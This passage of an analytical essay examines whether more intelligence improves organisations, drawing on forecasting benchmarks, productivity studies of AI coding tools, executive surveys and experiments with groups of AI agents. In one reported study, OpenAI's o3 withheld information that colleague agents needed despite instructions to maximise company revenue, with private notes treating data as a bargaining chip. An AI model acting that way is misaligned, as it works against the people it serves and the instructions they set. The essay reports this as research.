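An invented example shows what the gap might be worth. A flood costs an agency £1 million unless the agency has prepared for it. The cost of preparing varies and is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £1 million. If the forecast gives a flood the probability *p*, the agency prepares whenever doing so costs less than the expected loss of *p* million pounds. If the flood comes, the agency's average loss from having failed to prepare is (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>/2 million pounds. If no flood comes, it wastes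 an average of *p*<sup>2</sup>/2 million pounds on preparing. In both cases, the average loss in millions of pounds is half the forecast's Brier score.

An agency that always assumed a 50 per cent chance would therefore lose £125,000 per decision compared with one that had perfect foresight. With forecasts as good as GPT-4.5's it would lose £50,500, and with forecasts as good as the superforecasters' it would lose £40,500. Improving from GPT-4.5's accuracy to the superforecasters' would save £10,000 per decision, or 1 per cent of the amount at stake. That matters to an agency that makes thousands of such decisions, and a small advantage in accuracy can be worth much more when competing against a rival.

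Metaculus reported a larger gain. On yes-or-no questions, the bots' score rose from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.51 in spring 2026. If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70 per cent chance, these scores would correspond to the bots giving it about 60 and 68 per cent. The two tournaments used small, different sets of questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Much of a forecaster's accuracy comes from its information. ForecastBench runs its own basic models, which have no access to news, with and without the market price. Dominus found that without the price they scored 51.5 out of 100 on market questions, when always answering 50 per cent would score 50. A clever model with no recent information is therefore almost useless for such questions. With the price, ForecastBench's models scored 68.1, slightly worse than the 70.9 that the price alone would have scored.

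But better models still help when they do have the news. *AI Forecasting in 2026* found that in the first four Metaculus tournaments, the choice of model made the most difference to a bot's results, and that leading models kept improving by about 0.9 points a month. This trend doesn't show how accurate forecasts can become, and neither does the fact that markets, superforecasters and the best AI systems now make forecasts of similar quality. We would expect similar quality if all of them were near a limit, but also if they all drew on the same news and the AI systems relied on market prices.

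### Forecasts that decisions need

Most forecasting tournament questions are about what will happen, but an institution usually needs to know what would happen under each of its options. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions around 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement.

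Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an economy usually does badly after the opposition wins an election. The opposition may have caused this, or voters may have elected the opposition because the economy was already weak. The institute has started to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers, unlike governments, can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

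Astral Codex Ten adds that top forecasters, human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. They usually start from how often something happened in the past, a method that works badly when the rate of change is itself changing. But one shared mistake could explain all these errors, so they are weak evidence that the method has stopped working.

### Must a good leader predict well?

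The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that greater intelligence may help leaders less than it helps analysts if the future is hard to predict years ahead. They say superior information processing gives a large advantage in tasks with short horizons and clear feedback, such as chess or programming. But a chief executive's strategy plays out over years, and so many unforeseeable things happen in that time that a brilliant plan may do little better than a sensible one. A human executive who used AI for the shorter tasks might therefore compete well against an AI executive. Barak and Edelman consider their claims only more likely true than false.

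Suppose an executive must choose between two strategies. Their difference in profit follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £100 million, and her forecasts of it have a correlation *r* with the truth. By following her forecasts she earns, on average, about £40 million × *r* more than by tossing a coin. If *r* is 0.2 and chance prevents anyone from exceeding 0.3, perfect reasoning would earn her only another £4 million. If she started from the same 0.2 on a shorter-term decision with a limit of 0.9, it could earn her another £28 million.

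Most of the chief executives in the Swedish data were clever but not exceptionally so, which fits this argument and several other explanations equally well. Nobody has tested competent AI forecasters over periods of years, because such systems have not existed long enough.

The more serious weakness is that good strategy need not depend on good prediction. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests asking a superintelligence for plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Say demand for a product is equally likely to be high or low. A large factory would earn £100 million if demand is high and lose £80 million if it is low, an average gain of £10 million. A small factory that the firm can expand later would earn £70 million or lose £5 million, an average gain of £32.5 million. A firm with perfect foresight would build the large factory only when demand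 would be high, and gain £50 million on average. Foresight is therefore worth £40 million if the large factory is the only plan, but only £17.5 million once somebody has thought of the small one. Intelligence can thus improve a decision without improving any forecast, though some choices, such as whether to sign a treaty or build a dam, offer much less room for this.

An institution can also get evidence sooner. It might try a policy in three towns before adopting it nationally, and a more intelligent institution would probably design a more informative trial. The vaccine agency could approve a vaccine for the people at greatest risk and keep following the trial volunteers. It would still have to wait three years to learn whether protection lasts that long, unless it found an early sign, such as antibody levels, that reliably predicted this.

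Better thinking can also make events more predictable. Expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they rarely need to foresee more than one shot. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that control usually works this way. A firm does something similar when it signs a ten-year contract instead of guessing future prices. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that it would stop one from outsmarting people.

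These replies undermine the argument that leaders gain little from intelligence because events are unpredictable, but they do not show that the gains would be large. Shaping events takes money, authority or other people's consent. For example, a firm that cannot find a supplier willing to sign a ten-year contract still has to guess the future price.

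## If thinking becomes cheap, what still holds organisations back?

Suppose the vaccine agency takes ten weeks to decide whether to approve a vaccine for a new age group. Its staff spend three weeks analysing the data and the other seven consulting doctors, waiting for records that the manufacturer left out and getting the director's approval. If they learn to analyse data three times as fast, the agency decides two weeks sooner. If they learn to do it instantly, the agency gains only one more week.

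If the three weeks of analysis go *s* times as fast, the decision takes 3/*s* + 7 weeks instead of ten, so the agency decides 10/(3/*s* + 7) times as fast as before. This can never exceed 10/7, or about 1.43. As analysis speeds up, the other stages become more important, because cutting a week of consultation shortens a ten-week process by 10 per cent but a seven-week process by 14 per cent.

The timetable leaves out two other possible gains. The agency could keep its three weeks and use them to study many more groups of patients, which might improve the decision without speeding it up. It could also handle more vaccines, because much of the seven weeks is waiting, and the waits can overlap. Each decision would still take at least seven weeks, but the agency might make several times as many a year before the director ran out of time to read the files.

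*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports on AutoIND, a tool that drafts the applications drug companies submit in the United States before they first test a drug on people. It cut the time needed for a first draft by about 97 per cent. If drafting had taken three weeks of a ten-week process, the whole process would still have taken 7.1 weeks. The paper reads partly like an advertisement (it calls such tools "strategically superior to traditional approaches"), and experts still have to correct the drafts.

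### When intelligence and physical work are complements

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence part, *I*, which people could do remotely, and a physical part, *P*, which needs a body or a machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. Total output is

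*Y* = [τ*P*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − τ)*I*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

where τ is the weight of the physical part and ρ measures how easily one part can replace the other.

If ρ is negative, the two parts are complements. As intelligence grows, *I*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero, so output approaches a limit of τ<sup>1/ρ</sup>*P*. With Kording and Marinescu's main values, τ = 0.2 and ρ = −0.67, that limit is about 11 times *P*.

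The agency's timetable is a special case of this formula. If *P* is the speed of consultation and *I* the speed of analysis, both relative to today, then setting τ = 0.7 and ρ = −1 gives the agency's overall speed, with the same ceiling of 1/0.7, or 1.43. With ρ = −1 and equal weights, the formula becomes the harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues use for skills.

The ceiling exists because ρ is negative and *P* stays fixed. If ρ is positive, the two parts are substitutes, and output grows without limit as intelligence grows. The table shows output for four values of ρ that Kording and Marinescu use in their simulations, with *P* fixed at 1 and τ at 0.2.

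| Intelligence | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.67 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 33 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 10.4 | 163 | 487 |
| Unlimited | approaches 5 | approaches 11 | approaches 9.8 million | no ceiling |

When ρ is −0.1, intelligence and physical work are still complements, so output has a ceiling. But output reaches 163 times its starting level when intelligence grows a thousandfold, and the ceiling is so far away that it hardly matters. We therefore need to know how strongly the two depend on each other, not just that they are complements. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has measured this directly. They take their main value for ρ from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with machines.

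Their other evidence is also open to more than one explanation. They cite the plateau in cognitive scores among top Swedish earners, which, as explained earlier, reveals little about the returns to ability. They also cite studies in which workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time in Denmark and 5 per cent in the United States. These savings may be small because more intelligence no longer helps much, because early chatbots weren't good enough, or because people seldom used them.

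Even a low ceiling would rise with physical production. If *P* grew by 3.4 per cent a year, as the amount of capital used in the American economy did between 1987 and 2024, the ceiling would double in about 21 years.

### Which limits weaken over time?

Amodei's phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" comes from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which imagines millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. He thinks their effect would fall somewhere between adding very little and transforming the world within days, and he lists five things that would hold them back.

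| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | How it might weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, so experiments on them take time | Laboratory methods could replace some experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | AI could speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator |
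| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead | New techniques could make biology easier to understand and control, though chaos would remain |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power | People could improve the clinical trial system or create places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | They don't weaken |

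Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence severely at first. He thinks that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" all of them except physical laws, although the others may never disappear completely. He calls the speed and order of these changes the key question and describes his own predictions as guesses.

Amodei is optimistic partly because people could have made some discoveries much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Cleverer researchers might well have seen this sooner. But such cases are easy to find in hindsight, and Amodei runs a company that sells AI.

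In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objects that Amodei is too cautious, because nobody can be confident that these bottlenecks can't be avoided. That is true, but an organisation still can't know from this how long it will have to wait for a way around them.

The seven weeks in the agency's timetable would probably shrink unevenly. The manufacturer could use AI to check its file for missing records before submitting it, which might remove most of the wait for them. Consultation is harder to shorten, and the agency may not want to shorten it much. Doctors may know things that are not in the data, and patients may be less willing to take a vaccine if nobody consulted their doctors. So some of what Amodei counts as constraints from humans can be part of deciding well.

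His list also leaves out the costs of coordination discussed earlier, which millions of copies working together might face too.

### More code, but not much more software

Software companies adopted AI early and keep detailed records of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

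| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model much like Kording and Marinescu's, in which programmers at each stage combine the previous stage's output with further effort, such as checking the code or deciding how the pieces should fit together. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between that output and the further effort is 0.25 (ρ = −3), which makes them much stronger complements than physical work and intelligence are in Kording and Marinescu's main case.

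Suppose that 1 per cent more code raises the next stage's output by half a per cent. With this elasticity, even an unlimited amount of code would raise that output by only 26 per cent. The calculation assumes that people put no extra effort into the next stage. In practice, as Demirer and colleagues recognise, programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

They also looked at four online stores and download sites for software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

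Reviewing code and deciding what to build also take intelligence, so the results do not show that intelligence in general has reached a ceiling. AI had made writing code much easier, but the other kinds of thinking only somewhat easier. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the ceiling disappears if AI can do every stage without human review. Users' attention is a different limit, because people have only so many hours to try new apps, however good the programmers' tools are.

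*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 to examine how a similar bottleneck developed inside one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests that each engineer got accepted per month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

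AI probably did not cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, and neither gain was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

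The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. By these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review.

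Accepting a change to the code is a decision, so the company was making many more decisions with less human thought about each. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that the decisions did not suddenly get worse. But this measure misses problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would gain.

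### What executives report

Across the wider economy, the reported effects are smaller. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of firms actively used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

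The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. If their staff used it as little, we would expect small effects even from an excellent tool. Executives' impressions are also a rough measure of productivity, and many executives would probably not notice a 1 per cent change.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives and also found that most firms had adopted AI widely but not deeply. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, an earlier version of the study, reports more positive effects, with gains in output per worker that were largest in finance and highly skilled services.

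The consultancy McKinsey, which has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI, runs an annual survey. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12 per cent of all respondents were expanding agents in IT, compared with 3 per cent in manufacturing. This gap is consistent with physical work limiting the value of AI, but it could also reflect IT departments' tendency to try new software first.

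### Do organisations decide better with AI?

A company can release 30 per cent more software and still build the wrong products. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that companies in McKinsey's survey thought AI helped them make decisions, but they were judging their own decisions.

Courts allow a better test, because officials can check whether a defendant released before trial came to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses New York City records to estimate that letting an algorithm choose whom to release could reduce crime, including missed court dates, by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people.

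But giving a judge predictions may achieve much less. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in which a judge saw an algorithm's assessment in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail detectably more accurate. The algorithm was a simple scoring system, so a better one might have helped more. Still, a prediction can improve a decision only if the judge has reason to trust it and changes her mind in the right cases.

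Evidence on managers supports the same conclusion. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave an AI adviser to randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2023). On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on business performance, but owners who had been doing well benefited, while those who had been doing badly did worse. Perhaps good advice helps only people who can recognise which parts of it suit their business.

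AAAI, a large AI conference, provided AI reviews alongside human ones when choosing papers for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9 per cent of the authors and reviewers who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8 per cent said that one had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. A review that changes nobody's mind can still be useful to an author, but it doesn't affect which papers the conference accepts.

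In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged 81.8 per cent of the points that only AI reviewers had raised to be correct. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers. This overlap suggests that a journal would learn less from adding a third AI reviewer than from adding one AI reviewer to a human panel, although it isn't the same as a correlation between the reviewers' errors.

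These studies show that AI can improve the information available to decision-makers. None of them measures whether AI leads a large company or a government ministry to make better decisions, which would be much harder to find out for the reasons discussed at the beginning.

### A lag or a ceiling?

Modest gains so far may mean only that organisations need time to change. The economic historian Paul David argued this about computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), comparing them with electric motors. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first commercial power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories.

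Many factory owners who adopted electricity began by replacing a steam engine with one large motor and keeping the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work flowed and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Productivity in American manufacturing began to grow much faster only in the 1920s.

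Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) add in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics can make such a delay look worse than it is. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Its measured productivity falls by 10 per cent because the statistics include the 90 units it still produces but not the new procedures. If the redesign later raises the 100 workers' total output to 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, although the firm is only 20 per cent more productive than when it started.

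Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such hidden investments in computers and software would raise the official figure for American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent.

Baslandze and colleagues also suspect that AI's benefits take time to appear in firms' revenue. But they found that the typical firm had invested little more in capital and had mostly bought subscriptions. New procedures and training do not usually count as capital, so firms could be reorganising in ways that this measure misses. However, a firm that has only bought subscriptions is like a factory that has replaced its steam engine and kept the belts, and waiting longer will not help it much.

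A lag and a ceiling can look identical after one year. Suppose two firms both gain 10 per cent in their first year with AI, but one is heading towards a total gain of 12 per cent and the other towards 60 per cent. Each year, each firm closes its own constant fraction of the gap between its current gain and that total. By the end of the third year, the first firm has gained 11.9 per cent and the second 25.3 per cent.

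Researchers therefore need to follow the same organisations for several years. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains grew with experience. After three months with AI tools, developers produced 1.51 times as many pull requests as before adoption, rising to 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. But the AI models were improving over the same period, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from any delayed benefit of adoption.

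A company could test whether it is limited by its AI model or by how its teams use it by keeping some randomly chosen teams on an old model. If those teams kept improving, they would be getting better at using the model or reorganising their work around it. If only the teams with newer models improved, the old model would have been holding them back.

Developers at the same company gained 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. People may have to rebuild old code before they can benefit, as they would an old factory building. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. It would help to compare new firms designed around AI with established firms in the same business, as long as researchers included the new firms that failed.

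The most informative experiment would vary AI and the organisation separately. An agency with many similar offices could give some better AI, some help with reorganising, some both and some neither. If better AI helped only the offices that had reorganised, the others would be in a lag. If it helped neither group, even after several years, while extra data or more inspectors did help, the offices would have reached a ceiling for the time being. The agency should also record how long each stage takes and have independent experts score the decisions, or it might find only that the offices had become faster.

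What holds an organisation back can also depend on who is trying to change it. If the law requires four weeks of consultation on a vaccine, the agency's staff can't shorten that by reorganising, but a legislature could change the law.

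## What happens when intelligence and structure are varied separately in groups of AI agents?

An agency might need years to test better AI and better procedures separately in dozens of offices. Researchers can run a similar experiment much faster with groups of AI agents by switching to a more capable model or changing the rules. They can also run the same case many times, so luck matters less.

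Suppose a group of agents solves these numbers of problems out of 100 (the figures are invented).

| | Poor rules | Good rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker members | 40 | 80 |
| Stronger members | 60 | 85 |

Stronger members add 20 solved problems under poor rules but only 5 under good ones. A ministry that brought in stronger members and better rules at the same time would see the total rise from 40 to 85, but not how much each change contributed.

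### Sixteen clue cards

Han made this kind of comparison on several artificial tasks. In one, a group has to find the right answer among twelve, labelled A to L. Each of sixteen cards carries a clue, for example that the answer is neither K nor E, and no agent holds enough cards to work out the answer alone. In the organised version, four agents each receive four different cards and copy them out in a standard form. Software checks each copy against the original and enters the correct ones in a shared table. A final agent reads the table and answers.

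The organised groups used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and always found the answer. Han gave a related model with 70 billion parameters the same cards and number of turns, but no shared table. The larger model was right only about 42 per cent of the time, 58 percentage points below the small one (95 per cent interval for the difference 44 to 72).

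The groups' accuracy depended heavily on how Han dealt the cards. When three agents had two cards each, their combined cards never contained enough clues to identify a single answer, and the groups were right 26 per cent of the time. A more intelligent final agent would still not have known what was on the missing cards. When three agents had four cards each, some of them duplicates, accuracy rose to 96 per cent.

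Organisation also helped when the evidence was misleading. In another task, most of the reports repeated the same mistaken clue, so votes and debates did not remove it. A rule that checked each report against the original record let the small model beat the large one by 68 points.

Han tested whether any additional procedure would have helped, simply by making the agents go over the problem again. The tests kept the procedures but broke the information they relied on. In one test, a report contained a false clue in the correct format. Checking only the format let the clue through, while checking against the original record raised accuracy by 50 points, so the benefit came from what the rule checked.

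Han also simulated agents who could gain privately by reporting falsely. Auditing a tenth of the reports doubled the group's accuracy, from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent. Without audits, even groups of more capable agents reached only 40 per cent. If auditors could not tell whether a report was false, no penalty Han tried made a difference. These agents were simple programs. When Han put language models in the same position, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment could not show whether audits would restrain them.

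### When a better model makes a rule unnecessary

Han then gave three more capable models three other tasks: keeping track of facts as new reports replaced old ones, working out which agents had the right expertise, and allowing for agents that might mislead them. Han measured how much more a working rule helped than a broken version of it. DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited a great deal, Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in any of the three tasks.

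Claude evidently did for itself what the rules did for the other models, because it could see all the records. This result can't be extended to the clue cards, which Han did not include in this comparison. With only ten runs for each model and task, the comparison could also have missed a small benefit.

Rules that do some of the members' thinking should therefore become less useful as the members improve. For example, Han wrote a rule for choosing which passages a model should read before answering a question. The rule found more relevant passages than a keyword search did, but a model trained to choose passages did better still. Rules that give members information they would otherwise lack should stay useful longer.

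Han's organised groups also had the advantage of software that checked every copy and compiled the table, which few real groups have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, tested the same small model without such help. Five agents spent three rounds discussing a hidden profile like those psychologists gave to students. They picked the right candidate out of four only 18 per cent of the time, less often than they would have by guessing.

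The agents mentioned all the facts they held separately in only 6 per cent of cases. They also tended not to disagree with one another. When an agent and its four colleagues all preferred the wrong candidate, the agent changed its choice 4 per cent of the time. This rose to 63 per cent when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the colleagues' messages with messages about other cases.

A single agent that saw all the facts was right 92.5 per cent of the time and processed about a thirtieth as much text. Li and colleagues (2026), whom Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites, found a similar gap across 15 models. Groups that had to pool their information were right 30 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for single agents that had all of it.

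Han and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used different puzzles, so the gap between 18 and 100 per cent does not measure how much the shared table helped. But free discussion clearly worked less well than arranging who tells whom what. The single agent's success also suggests that AI organisations may not need some of the structure that human ones do. A vaccine agency divides a trial report among specialists partly because nobody has time to read all of it. If one agent can read and understand the whole report, dividing it only creates a risk that something will be missed.

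### Agents that don't help each other

Agents can also fail to pass on information that they know a colleague needs. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using an imaginary company where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of the same model work for 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, such as the budgets of various departments. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces of information. A public directory shows which agent has each piece. Agents may ask for and send as much as they like, and they keep a copy of anything they send.

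The instructions tell every agent to maximise the company's total revenue. A completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it and nothing for the agents that supplied the information. The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send everything others ask for, and submit each task as soon as possible. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy completed 204.

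To find out why real agents fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. In one version, software sent every request, so the agents only had to answer requests and submit their tasks. In the other, software answered every request, so the agents only had to send requests and submit their tasks. The table shows the percentage of the ideal 204 tasks that each model's groups completed.

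| Model | Nothing automated | Software sends requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 was able to do the work, since it came close to the ideal when software did the answering. When o3 did the answering itself, it completed only a sixth of the possible tasks. About 39 per cent of the private notes it wrote before acting mentioned withholding information or bargaining with it, and one called a figure "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. A model's notes may not show why it acts as it does, but these fit o3's behaviour.

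The less capable o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as o3. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, because the correlation between a model's general ranking and its result was only 0.16. Eight models are too few to support that conclusion, since the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. All eight date from 2025, and much more capable models exist now.

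The figure for o3-mini also needs checking. The percentage in the table is based on 103 tasks per run, but an appendix lists only 27, which would put o3-mini below o3's 34. Results for o3-mini in longer runs and larger groups fit the higher figure better.

The test does not cleanly separate unwillingness from inability, either. When software took over the requests, o3-mini's groups did far worse, although their job should have become easier. They had answered 95 per cent of requests when nothing was automated, so they were hardly unwilling to share. The volume of automatic requests may have distracted them, since they submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which they had all the information, down from 95 per cent.

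Small changes to the rules greatly increased some models' output. When agents received $1,000 for each piece of information they sent, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100, still less than half the ideal. Spelling out the best policy raised o3's output by 83 per cent and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared most of what others asked for, gained little or nothing from either change.

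These agents did not have the kind of conflict of interest that the gardeners and factory managers had. They lost nothing by helping, and they were instructed to help. In the Warwick experiment, more intelligent students cooperated more because they saw that betrayal would leave them worse off later. An AI model's willingness to cooperate may depend more on how it was trained than on how well it reasons, but Yadav and colleagues did not vary the training.

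### Does a capable agent need colleagues?

Yadav and colleagues also doubled the groups to 20 agents, which doubled the ideal output to 400 tasks. Output per agent fell by 9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that even two models working together did worse than one alone.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for a general rule about when teams help. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from three companies. Agents in a team worked separately, debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or both reported to a coordinator and talked among themselves. The table shows the difference in performance between a single agent and the best and worst kinds of team.

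| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |
| Routine office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |

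Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the firm's operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials into place and makes the object. A team might assign one agent to look up the recipe, another to check materials that everyone could already see, and a third to make the object, even though only the third agent's work was needed. The messages between them use effort that a single agent could have spent on the task.

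Kim and colleagues report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. They later published a version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

The 45 per cent comes from an equation that they fitted to 260 results. In the equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

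0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45 per cent.

The exact figure is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exactly right, the turning point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. In the table, a team did best at office work, where single agents succeeded most often. Single agents did about equally well at financial analysis and at operating a computer, but the best teams gained 81 per cent at financial analysis and 2 per cent at operating a computer. How easily agents can divide a task seems to matter more than how well one agent does it.

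The 45 per cent figure concerns the benefit of adding agents and does not mark a point beyond which intelligence stops helping. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better, and that success rose roughly linearly with a model's score on a general index. They found no sign of diminishing returns over the range they tested, from 42 to 71 on that index.

### Why discussion can hurt able agents

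A simple model in *PACE* shows how such a turning point could arise. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a fraction *p* of agents are right, discussion changes that fraction by

*a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*,

which is positive only if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*).

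Let *a* be 0.18 and *b* be 0.22, which puts the turning point at 45 per cent. If 30 per cent of the agents start out right, a round of discussion adds 6 percentage points. If 70 per cent start out right, it subtracts 10, because there are more right agents to mislead and fewer wrong ones to correct.

The model treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but more capable agents might be better at spotting a bad argument. If they switched from right to wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the turning point would rise to 90 per cent. Any threshold found with today's agents might therefore shift with later ones.

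### More agents or just more attempts?

A team of five agents that debates for two rounds answers each question ten times. If it beats one agent answering once, the improvement may come from the debate or from the extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore re-examined nine studies to compare the teams with a single agent that could answer several times and take a majority vote.

In one of these studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), single answers were right 67 per cent of the time and debates between five agents reached 71.5 per cent. A simple vote on the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, did better than debate, at 74.7 per cent.

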